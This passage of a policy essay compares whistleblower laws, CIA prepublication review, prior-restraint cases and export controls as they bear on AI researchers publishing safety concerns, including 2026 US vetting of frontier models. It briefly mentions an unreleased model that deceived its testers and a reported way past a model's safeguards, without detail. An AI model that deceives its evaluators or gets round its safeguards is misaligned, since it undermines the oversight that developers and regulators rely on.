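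The directive covers breaches of law, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A company that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law even before anyone is hurt, so the directive may avoid the gap that the Right to Warn signatories described. A researcher needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach.

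A whistleblower can report to her employer or directly to an authority. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a channel for anonymous reports to its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

The directive also allows a whistleblower to go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can publish at once if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation. If she meets the conditions and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach, she is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The protection can extend to trade secrets.

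The rules in the EU's whistleblower directive resemble coordinated disclosure with a deadline. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so a researcher in California can't assume it protects her just because her employer sells its models in Europe.

### Section 43J in Britain

Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. For example, Google DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clause can't prevent a worker from making such a disclosure.

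The British act covers former workers as well as current ones. A worker may disclose information if she reasonably believes that disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, or a likely danger to someone's health or safety. The danger doesn't have to be unlawful or involve a minimum number of deaths. She can tell her employer, a lawyer or an official body on a government list. She may have trouble finding a listed body responsible for the danger because Britain has no general AI regulator, but the list also includes members of Parliament.

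A worker can go public under stricter conditions. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must show that publication is reasonable in the circumstances. Normally she must also have raised the matter with her employer or a listed body, or reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This last condition does not apply if the failure is exceptionally serious. A tribunal considers whom she told, so giving a document to a specialist journalist may be easier to justify than posting it publicly.

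Section 43J does not protect general criticism of a company. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure needs enough specific facts to tend to show the wrongdoing. An essay that calls a company reckless without such facts would not qualify, and the validity of a ban on disparagement would then depend on ordinary contract law.

### The securities rule and the complaint about OpenAI

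A US securities rule adopted in 2011, Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible violation of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement over such a report. The rule covers former employees and applies to private companies as well as listed ones. A researcher concerned about a danger to the public would need to show a connection to investors, such as evidence that the company had misled them about its safety testing, because the danger is not in itself a violation of securities law.

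In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They said the agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to government whistleblower payments. The Washington Post obtained their letter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

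Earlier cases show that the SEC can punish a company for the wording of a contract. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over confidentiality statements used in internal investigations, although it knew of nobody they had silenced. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower payments. One of the claims against OpenAI is similar to the Monolith case.

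### The trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 separately gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets included in court filings made under seal. This would let a researcher give officials the technical details they need to understand a report.

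The immunity does not cover disclosures in a paper or a post, or reports of a suspected danger that breaks no law. It applies to liability under trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors. An employer that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the federal act.

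| Law | Who it covers | Former staff | What they may report | To whom | Going public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | Not mentioned | Catastrophic dangers; violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Not explicitly protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted as of 5 November 2026) | Employees and contractors | Yes | Federal violations, security lapses, failure to respond to serious dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Not protected |
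| EU directive | People who learn of a breach through work | Yes | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer or authorities | Protected on conditions |
| Employment Rights Act, Britain | Workers | Yes | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Employer, lawyer, listed bodies | Protected on stricter conditions |
| Rule 21F-17, US | Any individual | Yes | Possible securities violations | SEC | Not protected |
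| Trade-secret immunity, US | Any individual | Yes | Suspected violations of law | Officials or a lawyer in confidence; sealed court filings | Not protected |

### What companies have published about their own channels

About three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients first raised the problem inside their company. Whether AI researchers can safely do the same depends partly on company policies, most of which have been secret.

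OpenAI is the main exception. Its revised Raising Concerns Policy, published in January 2026, forbids retaliation against employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules, and confirms that they may report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's Attorney General (OpenAI, 2026). Employees have also had an anonymous Integrity Line since April 2024. Compliance, legal, employee relations and security staff handle reports of possible violations, and some may reach a committee of the board.

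This falls short of the Right to Warn letter's second request, a channel for taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The security team may also be the wrong recipient for someone worried about being accused of a leak, as the dismissals of autumn 2026 showed. The right to raise issues does not include a right to publish them, and OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

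In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies that had published its whistleblowing policy. The others included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral. None of the major companies published figures on how many reports it received or what came of them, so a new employee couldn't tell whether the reporting channels worked.

SB 53 requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an internal process for reporting anonymously. Developers must update the person who made the report monthly and share reports with directors quarterly. But as LawAI notes, the law does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify that person, which may be easy if only a few employees are eligible to use the process.

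### Why a protected report seldom becomes a publication

When a safety researcher in California reports a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, the report is exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of such reports, but only with anonymised and combined information. Other scientists won't be able to check the researcher's evidence, and a rival developer about to make the same mistake may not hear of it.

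SB 53 gives her no explicit protection if she publishes the same evidence as a paper. She takes the same risk if she posts it online, gives it to a journalist or sends it to an outside safety organisation, which is neither an authority nor her manager. The former researcher who wanted to report in her essay that an unreleased model had deceived its testers would have the same problem, and she might not count as an employee. In Britain or the EU she could argue that the law protected her, but she would have to publish before a judge decided whether she had met the conditions.

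A confidential report can still do more than a paper if the recipient has the power to act. In California, it is uncertain whether the recipient has that power. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

### How far protection should extend

This lack of power is the main reason to protect publication as well. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Sayidali and colleagues argue that lawmakers already know how AI companies can silence staff, so they need not wait for a disaster before acting as they did in finance.

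Companies answer that staff know secrets worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, accept that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees give those secrets to rivals. They think the federal bill sensibly limits protection to reports made internally or to officials, though they concede that this leaves out disclosures to the media and watchdogs. An employee can also be wrong about a danger. A regulator can dismiss a mistaken report while the information stays private, but publication cannot be undone, and publishing a working attack on a model could itself cause harm.

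These arguments justify trying a confidential route first and leaving out dangerous details, but not permanent silence when an authority fails to act. The European rules show that a law can allow time for a private remedy and still limit the wait.

How much staff can disclose also depends on what their company calls a trade secret. Under Saunders's definition, a researcher could usually publish that a model failed a safety test without explaining how to build the model. If a company treats every unpublished test result as a trade secret, its promise to let staff raise concerns in public covers little more than opinions.

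## Review required by governments

Former US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officers must submit their writing for approval for the rest of their lives. This duty comes from a contract, like the duties of former AI company staff, but American courts have enforced it firmly. A government has much less power over researchers who have not signed such a contract.

### How the CIA reviews its staff's writing

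Every CIA officer signs a secrecy agreement on joining, and contractors sign a similar one. The CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, a guide for authors, explains that they must submit for review anything "intelligence related" that they intend to share with the public. This includes any topic on which they had access to classified information, even if it was not part of their daily work. They do not need review to write about unrelated subjects such as gardening or wine tasting.

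The board reviews work in any form, including novels, speeches, screenplays, CVs and tattoos. An author needs approval before showing a draft to an editor, co-author or family member, so a scientist who sent colleagues a rough draft for comments without approval would break the agreement.

For former staff, the test is whether the text contains classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security that they can identify or describe. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security. Facts that are harmless separately can be classified when combined. The CIA can block publication by current staff for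 broader reasons, such as harm to its own work.

Review of a manuscript takes days to months. Even a CV can take months, and the CIA asks people to submit no more than two career documents a year. An author who disagrees with the board can appeal to a senior official and then go to court. Anyone who publishes classified information, even by accident, may face civil and criminal penalties. The CIA describes its review as a "safe harbor" from that liability, although authors remain responsible for protecting secrets.

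### Marchetti, Snepp and Edgar

Three court cases established the limits of the agencies' review powers. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld an order that made Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, submit his writing to the agency. The court allowed the CIA to remove only classified information that the government had not officially disclosed. It said the agency should answer within 30 days and that Marchetti could ask a judge to review a refusal. The CIA first demanded 339 cuts to his book, then withdrew about half of them. His publisher printed the book in 1974 with blank spaces where the other passages had been.

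Frank Snepp, who had served with the CIA in Vietnam, published *Decent Interval* (1977), a criticism of the American evacuation of Saigon, without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court ruled against him for skipping the review and gave the government all his profits from the book. The majority reasoned that an author can't be trusted to judge alone what is harmless, and that foreign sources might stop helping an agency that could not control its former staff.

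The government has used the same remedy since. Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor who once worked at the Defense Department, told Federal News Network that the government had seized the earnings of a man who took part in the raid on Osama bin Laden and published a book without review.

In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials argued that the agencies' rules were so vague and broad that they violated the First Amendment. An appeals court found the rules reasonable under *Snepp*, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The agencies therefore don't have to show that a particular author is likely to reveal anything before making them submit their work.

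### The growth of the system

The CIA's review began as a small operation for people who knew the agency's most sensitive secrets. President Ronald Reagan tried to extend review to the roughly 119,000 government employees with access to "sensitive compartmented information", a closely held type of intelligence. Congress objected and he withdrew the plan, but the agencies then developed their own systems. Hathaway counted at least 17 review boards.

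By 2022, more than 1.5% of the US population, or about five million people, had some duty to submit their writing for review, according to an estimate cited by the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. That was roughly 40 times the number with access to compartmented information under Reagan. Some of the five million had never seen classified information. The institute is also an advocate, having represented the former officials in *Edgar*, but its requests for records showed that many agencies did not seem to have basic statistics of their own.

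At the time, the CIA expected to take more than a year to review a book. Hathaway said reviewing an opinion article could take months, by which time few readers would still be interested. When she asked the Defense Department what she did not need to submit, it said it would tell her once she had submitted everything. She could not submit every lecture. She also suspected that some of the former officials who comment on television every day were breaking the rules.

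The delays are therefore worst for people who try hardest to obey. People who leak deliberately do not submit manuscripts for review, so review can prevent only accidental disclosures. As the Knight Institute pointed out, criminal penalties already give authors a reason to avoid those. The useful comparison is between review with penalties and penalties alone. Nobody has published figures on how many accidental disclosures reviewers catch.

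### Evidence of uneven treatment

In *Till Death Do Us Part* (2015), Casey compared agencies' policies with the experiences of authors who had fought them and concluded that review was inconsistent at best and biased at worst. One of his examples is Anthony Shaffer, a retired army officer who had worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two army reviewers cleared his Afghanistan memoir, and his publisher began to print it. The intelligence agency then demanded its own review. The government paid nearly $50,000 to have the first edition destroyed, but some copies had already gone out, and readers published comparisons with the later version. These showed which passages the government considered sensitive, an example of the attention hazard that clumsy suppression can create.

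Shaffer sued, but the government would not let him see the original text of his book because he no longer had a security clearance. It also refused him a secure computer on which to identify the passages he disputed, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) article *Pre-Publication Review as a Secrecy Battleground*. Government lawyers told a court that another former officer, who had published without permission under the name Ishmael Jones, should have sued instead. FAS concluded that neither man could get a meaningful independent review, even though Shaffer had tried to follow the rules.

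Shaffer's case shows that two agencies can disagree about the same text. Other disputes offer evidence that reviewers favour friendly authors. Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent, argued in a 2011 book that harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects had been unnecessary. The FBI cleared the book, but the CIA demanded extensive cuts, including some of what he had said in public testimony to the Senate. The next year, a former head of the CIA's clandestine service published a defence of the same interrogations. In 2020, after a lawsuit, Soufan published his book with the missing passages restored.

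This looks like bias, but critics may also describe operations in more detail than defenders, who can rely on what the agency has already released. Casey's examples are disputes that became public, and authors whose critical books were cleared without trouble had no reason to complain. To measure bias, an auditor would need to compare decisions on similar manuscripts, including undisputed ones.

### Proposals for reform

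In 2017 the congressional intelligence committees told the director of national intelligence to write a common review policy by October 2018 that would provide for timely decisions, reasons for those decisions, and appeals. No such policy had appeared by 2022, when the Knight Institute proposed ten reforms. Most of them concern either the number of manuscripts agencies review or what happens when an agency is slow.

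To reduce the number of submissions, agencies would require review only from people who had held a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented information and had left within the past ten years. Those people would submit only work reasonably likely to contain or draw on classified information. Everyone else could submit voluntarily.

Agencies would have three days to review a text of under 1,500 words, 14 days for one of up to 10,000 words, and 30 days for anything longer. An agency that missed its deadline could not punish the author because the review was incomplete. Agencies would have to give reasons for cuts and decide appeals within the same time limits as the original review. If the author still disagreed, the agency would have to take the case to court, within five days if the work was urgent. The judge would weigh the public's interest in the information against the danger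 of releasing it, instead of asking only whether officials had classified it properly.

Requiring the agency to sue matters because most authors can't afford a lawsuit. Under the current system, the agency's decision stands whenever the author gives up.

Hathaway proposed simpler alternatives. Congress could abolish compulsory review and rely on criminal law, or make review voluntary and give anyone who submits a manuscript immunity from prosecution. It could also end the duty to submit between one and five years after someone leaves government. She said the secrets she had learned during her year at the Defense Department were no longer very interesting.

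### What would change if AI organisations copied the CIA

Under this system, a former AI researcher could send in her essay about a company's rushed testing and learn which passages the company objected to, instead of risking a lawsuit over the whole text. Clearance would protect her afterwards if the company agreed to be bound by it.

If AI researchers had to submit any writing "related" to AI to their former employers, the rule might cover almost everything they write, whereas a retired intelligence officer can write about other subjects. A researcher who moved to a university would need her old employer's permission for each paper, lecture and job application, and her new colleagues could not read a draft until the old employer had reviewed it. If she had worked for three companies, all three might have to approve the same paper.

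A private company's reviewers would face fewer limits than the CIA's. The First Amendment restricts the government, and Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. A company could write a contract that let it remove criticism, unless ordinary contract law or a whistleblower law stopped it. *Snepp* would be little help to the company, because the Supreme Court relied on the government's interest in protecting intelligence and on Snepp's position of trust. Taking an author's profits would achieve little because most research papers earn nothing, so a company would probably use equity as leverage instead.

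A government AI project could adopt the CIA's system much more easily. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work). Project staff with access to secrets would probably sign agreements like the CIA's. The unreleased test result in the researcher's essay might then be classified information about a vulnerability or capability, and publishing it could be a crime as well as a breach of contract.

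The number of submissions could soon overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose 5,000 people have left the project and each submits ten papers, talks and posts a year. That is 50,000 items a year, or 200 a day over 250 working days. If the reviewers can finish 160 a day, 10,000 items will be waiting after a year, about three months' work. The queue will keep growing until the project hires more reviewers or narrows the rules, or until people stop submitting.

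### Prior restraint and the *Progressive* case

An order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, because punishment after publication lets the public see the disputed material. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The newspapers had signed no secrecy agreement, and the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

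The strongest exception so far involved the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, worked out the bomb's basic design from interviews and public sources. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish his article. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it.

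In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article about nuclear weapons. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to building a bomb, but thought it might help a country get one faster. Wrongly stopping publication would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war, an error nobody could correct. The same asymmetry favours delay when a reviewer might learn more while waiting.

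The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the order had been lawful, so the case is weak authority for another such order. It also shows that a court order can achieve little if other people can reach the same result.

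The United States has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI, so the government would have to prove a serious and immediate danger to stop a paper on, for example, training models to find software flaws. But the existing act might cover a paper that explained how to use AI to design a nuclear weapon. Congress could extend the act's automatic secrecy to AI methods, but that would restrict a field in which thousands of people publish on related subjects every month.

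### The 1985 directive on open research

The Reagan administration considered tighter controls on science because it feared that the Soviet Union was learning from American universities. A 1982 report from the National Academy of Sciences found that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the American technology reaching the Soviet Union. In September 1985 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which set the policy that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Under the directive, if national security required control of federally funded research, the government should classify it.

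The presidential directive requires officials either to leave research open or to restrict it through a formal process with known rules. It discourages them from labelling a university paper "sensitive" and asking the author to withhold it. Later administrations reaffirmed the policy, but a president can replace it without asking Congress.

It also covers only some AI research, because it defines fundamental research as basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. A university paper on interpretability clearly qualifies, but a training method that a company develops for its next product probably doesn't, even if the science is the same.

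Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it. They can't classify a paper just because it worries them if its author used private money and had no access to classified information. The government can bring research under its control by paying for it. A separate law also allows it to keep a patent application secret, as it did when George Davida tried to patent his encryption device.

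### Export rules and published research

American export controls can apply to knowledge as well as goods. If a method is on the control list, explaining it to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export to that colleague's country, and the speaker may need a licence. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the rules have long covered source code and non-public technical data.

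Two exemptions keep most scientific papers outside these rules. The first covers "published" information, which anyone can obtain and share without restriction. It also covers sending a manuscript to a journal or conference with the intention of publishing. The second covers unpublished results of fundamental research, as long as the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions on doing so.

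A researcher may therefore need a licence to describe a controlled method to one foreign colleague but not to publish it openly. The exemption for published work makes more sense as a limit on the government's power over speech than as a way of keeping secrets. An essay in the Harvard Law Review traces it to First Amendment values of free access to information.

Pre-publication review can affect whether research is exempt from export rules. Research stays exempt if a sponsor only checks a paper briefly for patentable inventions or for confidential information the sponsor supplied. If the sponsor can refuse publication, the research loses the exemption until that restriction ends. A company that requires approval for every paper may therefore have to treat some of its unpublished work as subject to export rules, whereas a university that lets its researchers publish freely would not. Someone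 who voluntarily submits a paper to the government keeps the exemption for anything they release in line with the government's decision.

The courts have not fully settled how the First Amendment applies to code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption software he had written. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed that the rule was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they heard it.

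A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the unpublished weights of the largest AI models, but not published weights. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

### Conditions on biological research grants

A government can ask more of researchers when it pays for their work. In 2012, while the bird-flu papers were still under review, the US government directed its agencies to look for dangerous projects among the work they funded. Under a broader policy issued in May 2024, scientists were to identify such experiments at the proposal stage. Their institution would then assess the risks and send the agency a plan to reduce them, including by communicating the results responsibly. The agency could refuse or withdraw funding. The policy also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to watch for similar dangers in computer models used to design biological agents.

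Executive Order 14292 overturned this arrangement in May 2025. It required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, until a new policy was ready. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The National Institutes of Health asked its researchers to identify affected projects by the end of June. The 120-day deadline for the new policy passed in early September 2025 without a replacement.

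For some months, researchers therefore faced stricter penalties with less guidance about which experiments would lead to them. The change also moved the decision to an earlier stage of research, so a scientist whose grant was stopped had no results to discuss, whereas an author with a finished paper can argue about its contents. Both systems largely excluded privately funded scientists, although the order also called for a strategy to cover them. Any AI rule based on grants would leave a larger gap of this kind, because companies pay for so much of the leading research.

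Even a government funder can't demand complete control over what a researcher says. In 1991 a federal judge ruled on a contract for Stanford University to test an artificial heart device for the National Institutes of Health. One clause let officials block preliminary findings that might mislead the public or harm the agency. The judge held the clause unconstitutional because it was vague and gave officials too much power over the researchers' speech. A rule limited to specific dangers, with a short deadline and an appeal, would have a better chance in court.

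### Rules in Europe, Britain and China

European export law has similar exemptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but in 2012 the Netherlands told Ron Fouchier that he needed a licence before sending his revised bird-flu manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received it. A Dutch court later agreed that he had needed the licence, reasoning that the work had a practical purpose as well as a scientific one. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the licence was required. A European AI researcher whose paper described something on the control list might face the same argument about what counts as basic research.

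The European Union's AI Act regulates AI that companies put on the market or into use, and exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research. It is not designed for reviewing research before publication. Its duty to report serious incidents to regulators does not require a company to get their permission before publishing a paper about one.

In Britain, members of the intelligence services have a lifelong duty of secrecy under the Official Secrets Act 1989. Export rules include the usual research exemptions, and the patent office can order an inventor to keep an application secret. A committee of officials and media representatives advises editors when a story might harm national security, but editors can ignore the advice.

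China gives its institutions a more direct reason to check scientific papers, because its state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology and requires organisations to check information for secrets before publishing it. Universities commonly apply this requirement to papers. In 2020, notices from Chinese universities said that papers on the origin of COVID-19 needed central government approval before submission. That rule covered one politically sensitive subject, but the same institutions could apply similar rules to an area of AI if the government told them to.

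### US vetting of frontier models in 2026

In the United States, the main new controls of 2026 apply to AI models rather than papers. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an early draft of President Donald Trump's executive order would have made vetting compulsory, and that a later draft would have given the government 90 days of access. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary system that gives the government up to 30 days of access.

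Under Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can let the government examine such a model before giving it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

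Ten days later the Commerce Department nonetheless ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it turned the models off for everyone. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials acted after Amazon told them about a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said other models already on the market had the same weakness.

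On 26 June the department allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew the whole requirement, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The restrictions lasted 18 days.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the legal basis. The department cited a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technology, and another to require a licence when exports might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It had never before used the second power against all foreigners, or treated online access to a model as an export. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.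 Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

A legal software company with employees in Canada sued over the order, but the government's retreat may leave the judge with little to decide. If so, another company could receive the same kind of letter without knowing whether it is lawful.

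OpenAI accepted restrictions without a public order. In June the White House told it not to make GPT-5.6 generally available yet, and Altman told staff that the government would approve early customers one by one. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim called this a de facto licensing system. He thought the government was right to act, but criticised the lack of defined standards.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also accepts that reviewing dangerous models is reasonable in principle. But she objects that a developer can't tell which models the government will cover, when the 30 days start or how to challenge a decision. She proposes that the government publish the types of capability that trigger review but keep the detailed tests secret, and that a model be released automatically when time runs out. She compares this to encryption exports, for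 which the government published key lengths so that companies knew when they needed a licence.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. The administration later refused to give key documents to Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the framework calls only for models, but the executive order gives officials no power to demand a researcher's paper.

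### Whether vetting reaches papers, methods and test results

| Material | Executive Order 14409 | US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper on a training method | Does not provide for review | Do not apply |
| Unpublished method explained to a foreign colleague | Does not provide for review | May require a licence if the method is on the control list |
| Unreleased frontier model | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Commerce claimed power over access in June, but no court has confirmed it |
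| Company's own test results | Does not provide for review | Do not apply once published |
| Results of the government's classified test | Officials decide who receives them | Classification is the main restriction |

The export exemption for published software might protect model weights that are already public, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have made a similar argument about widely available software. But that argument is harder to make for Mythos, because nobody outside the company could download it. The June order leaves it unclear whether the government could intervene before a developer releases weights for the first time.

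The clearest effect on publication has been inside the government. In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small Commerce Department unit that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November the unit, by then renamed, had still not resumed publishing them. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the unit's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, leading critics to fear that the office could alter or soften unwelcome findings.

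The government can do this without any new power over private researchers, because it employs the people who wrote the reports. But the public loses findings that other researchers can't easily replace, since few of them can test a model before its release. Some findings still reach the public through the companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models described weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute, but none found by the American unit. If companies kept new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them, as the White House reportedly asked, the institute's findings would also reach the public later.

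Companies may also consult the government about publishing their own findings, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses. They had no published legal duty to ask, but a developer that needs the same officials' goodwill for its next model has a reason to follow their advice.

The classified test could eventually bring some AI researchers under the lifelong system described by Hathaway. The executive order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers. Anyone who receives compartmented information must first sign a standard government form, and from then on must submit writing that "relates to" that information for review. A specialist who signed to see a model's results in one cyber test might need permission to publish papers on the same subject long after the model was obsolete.
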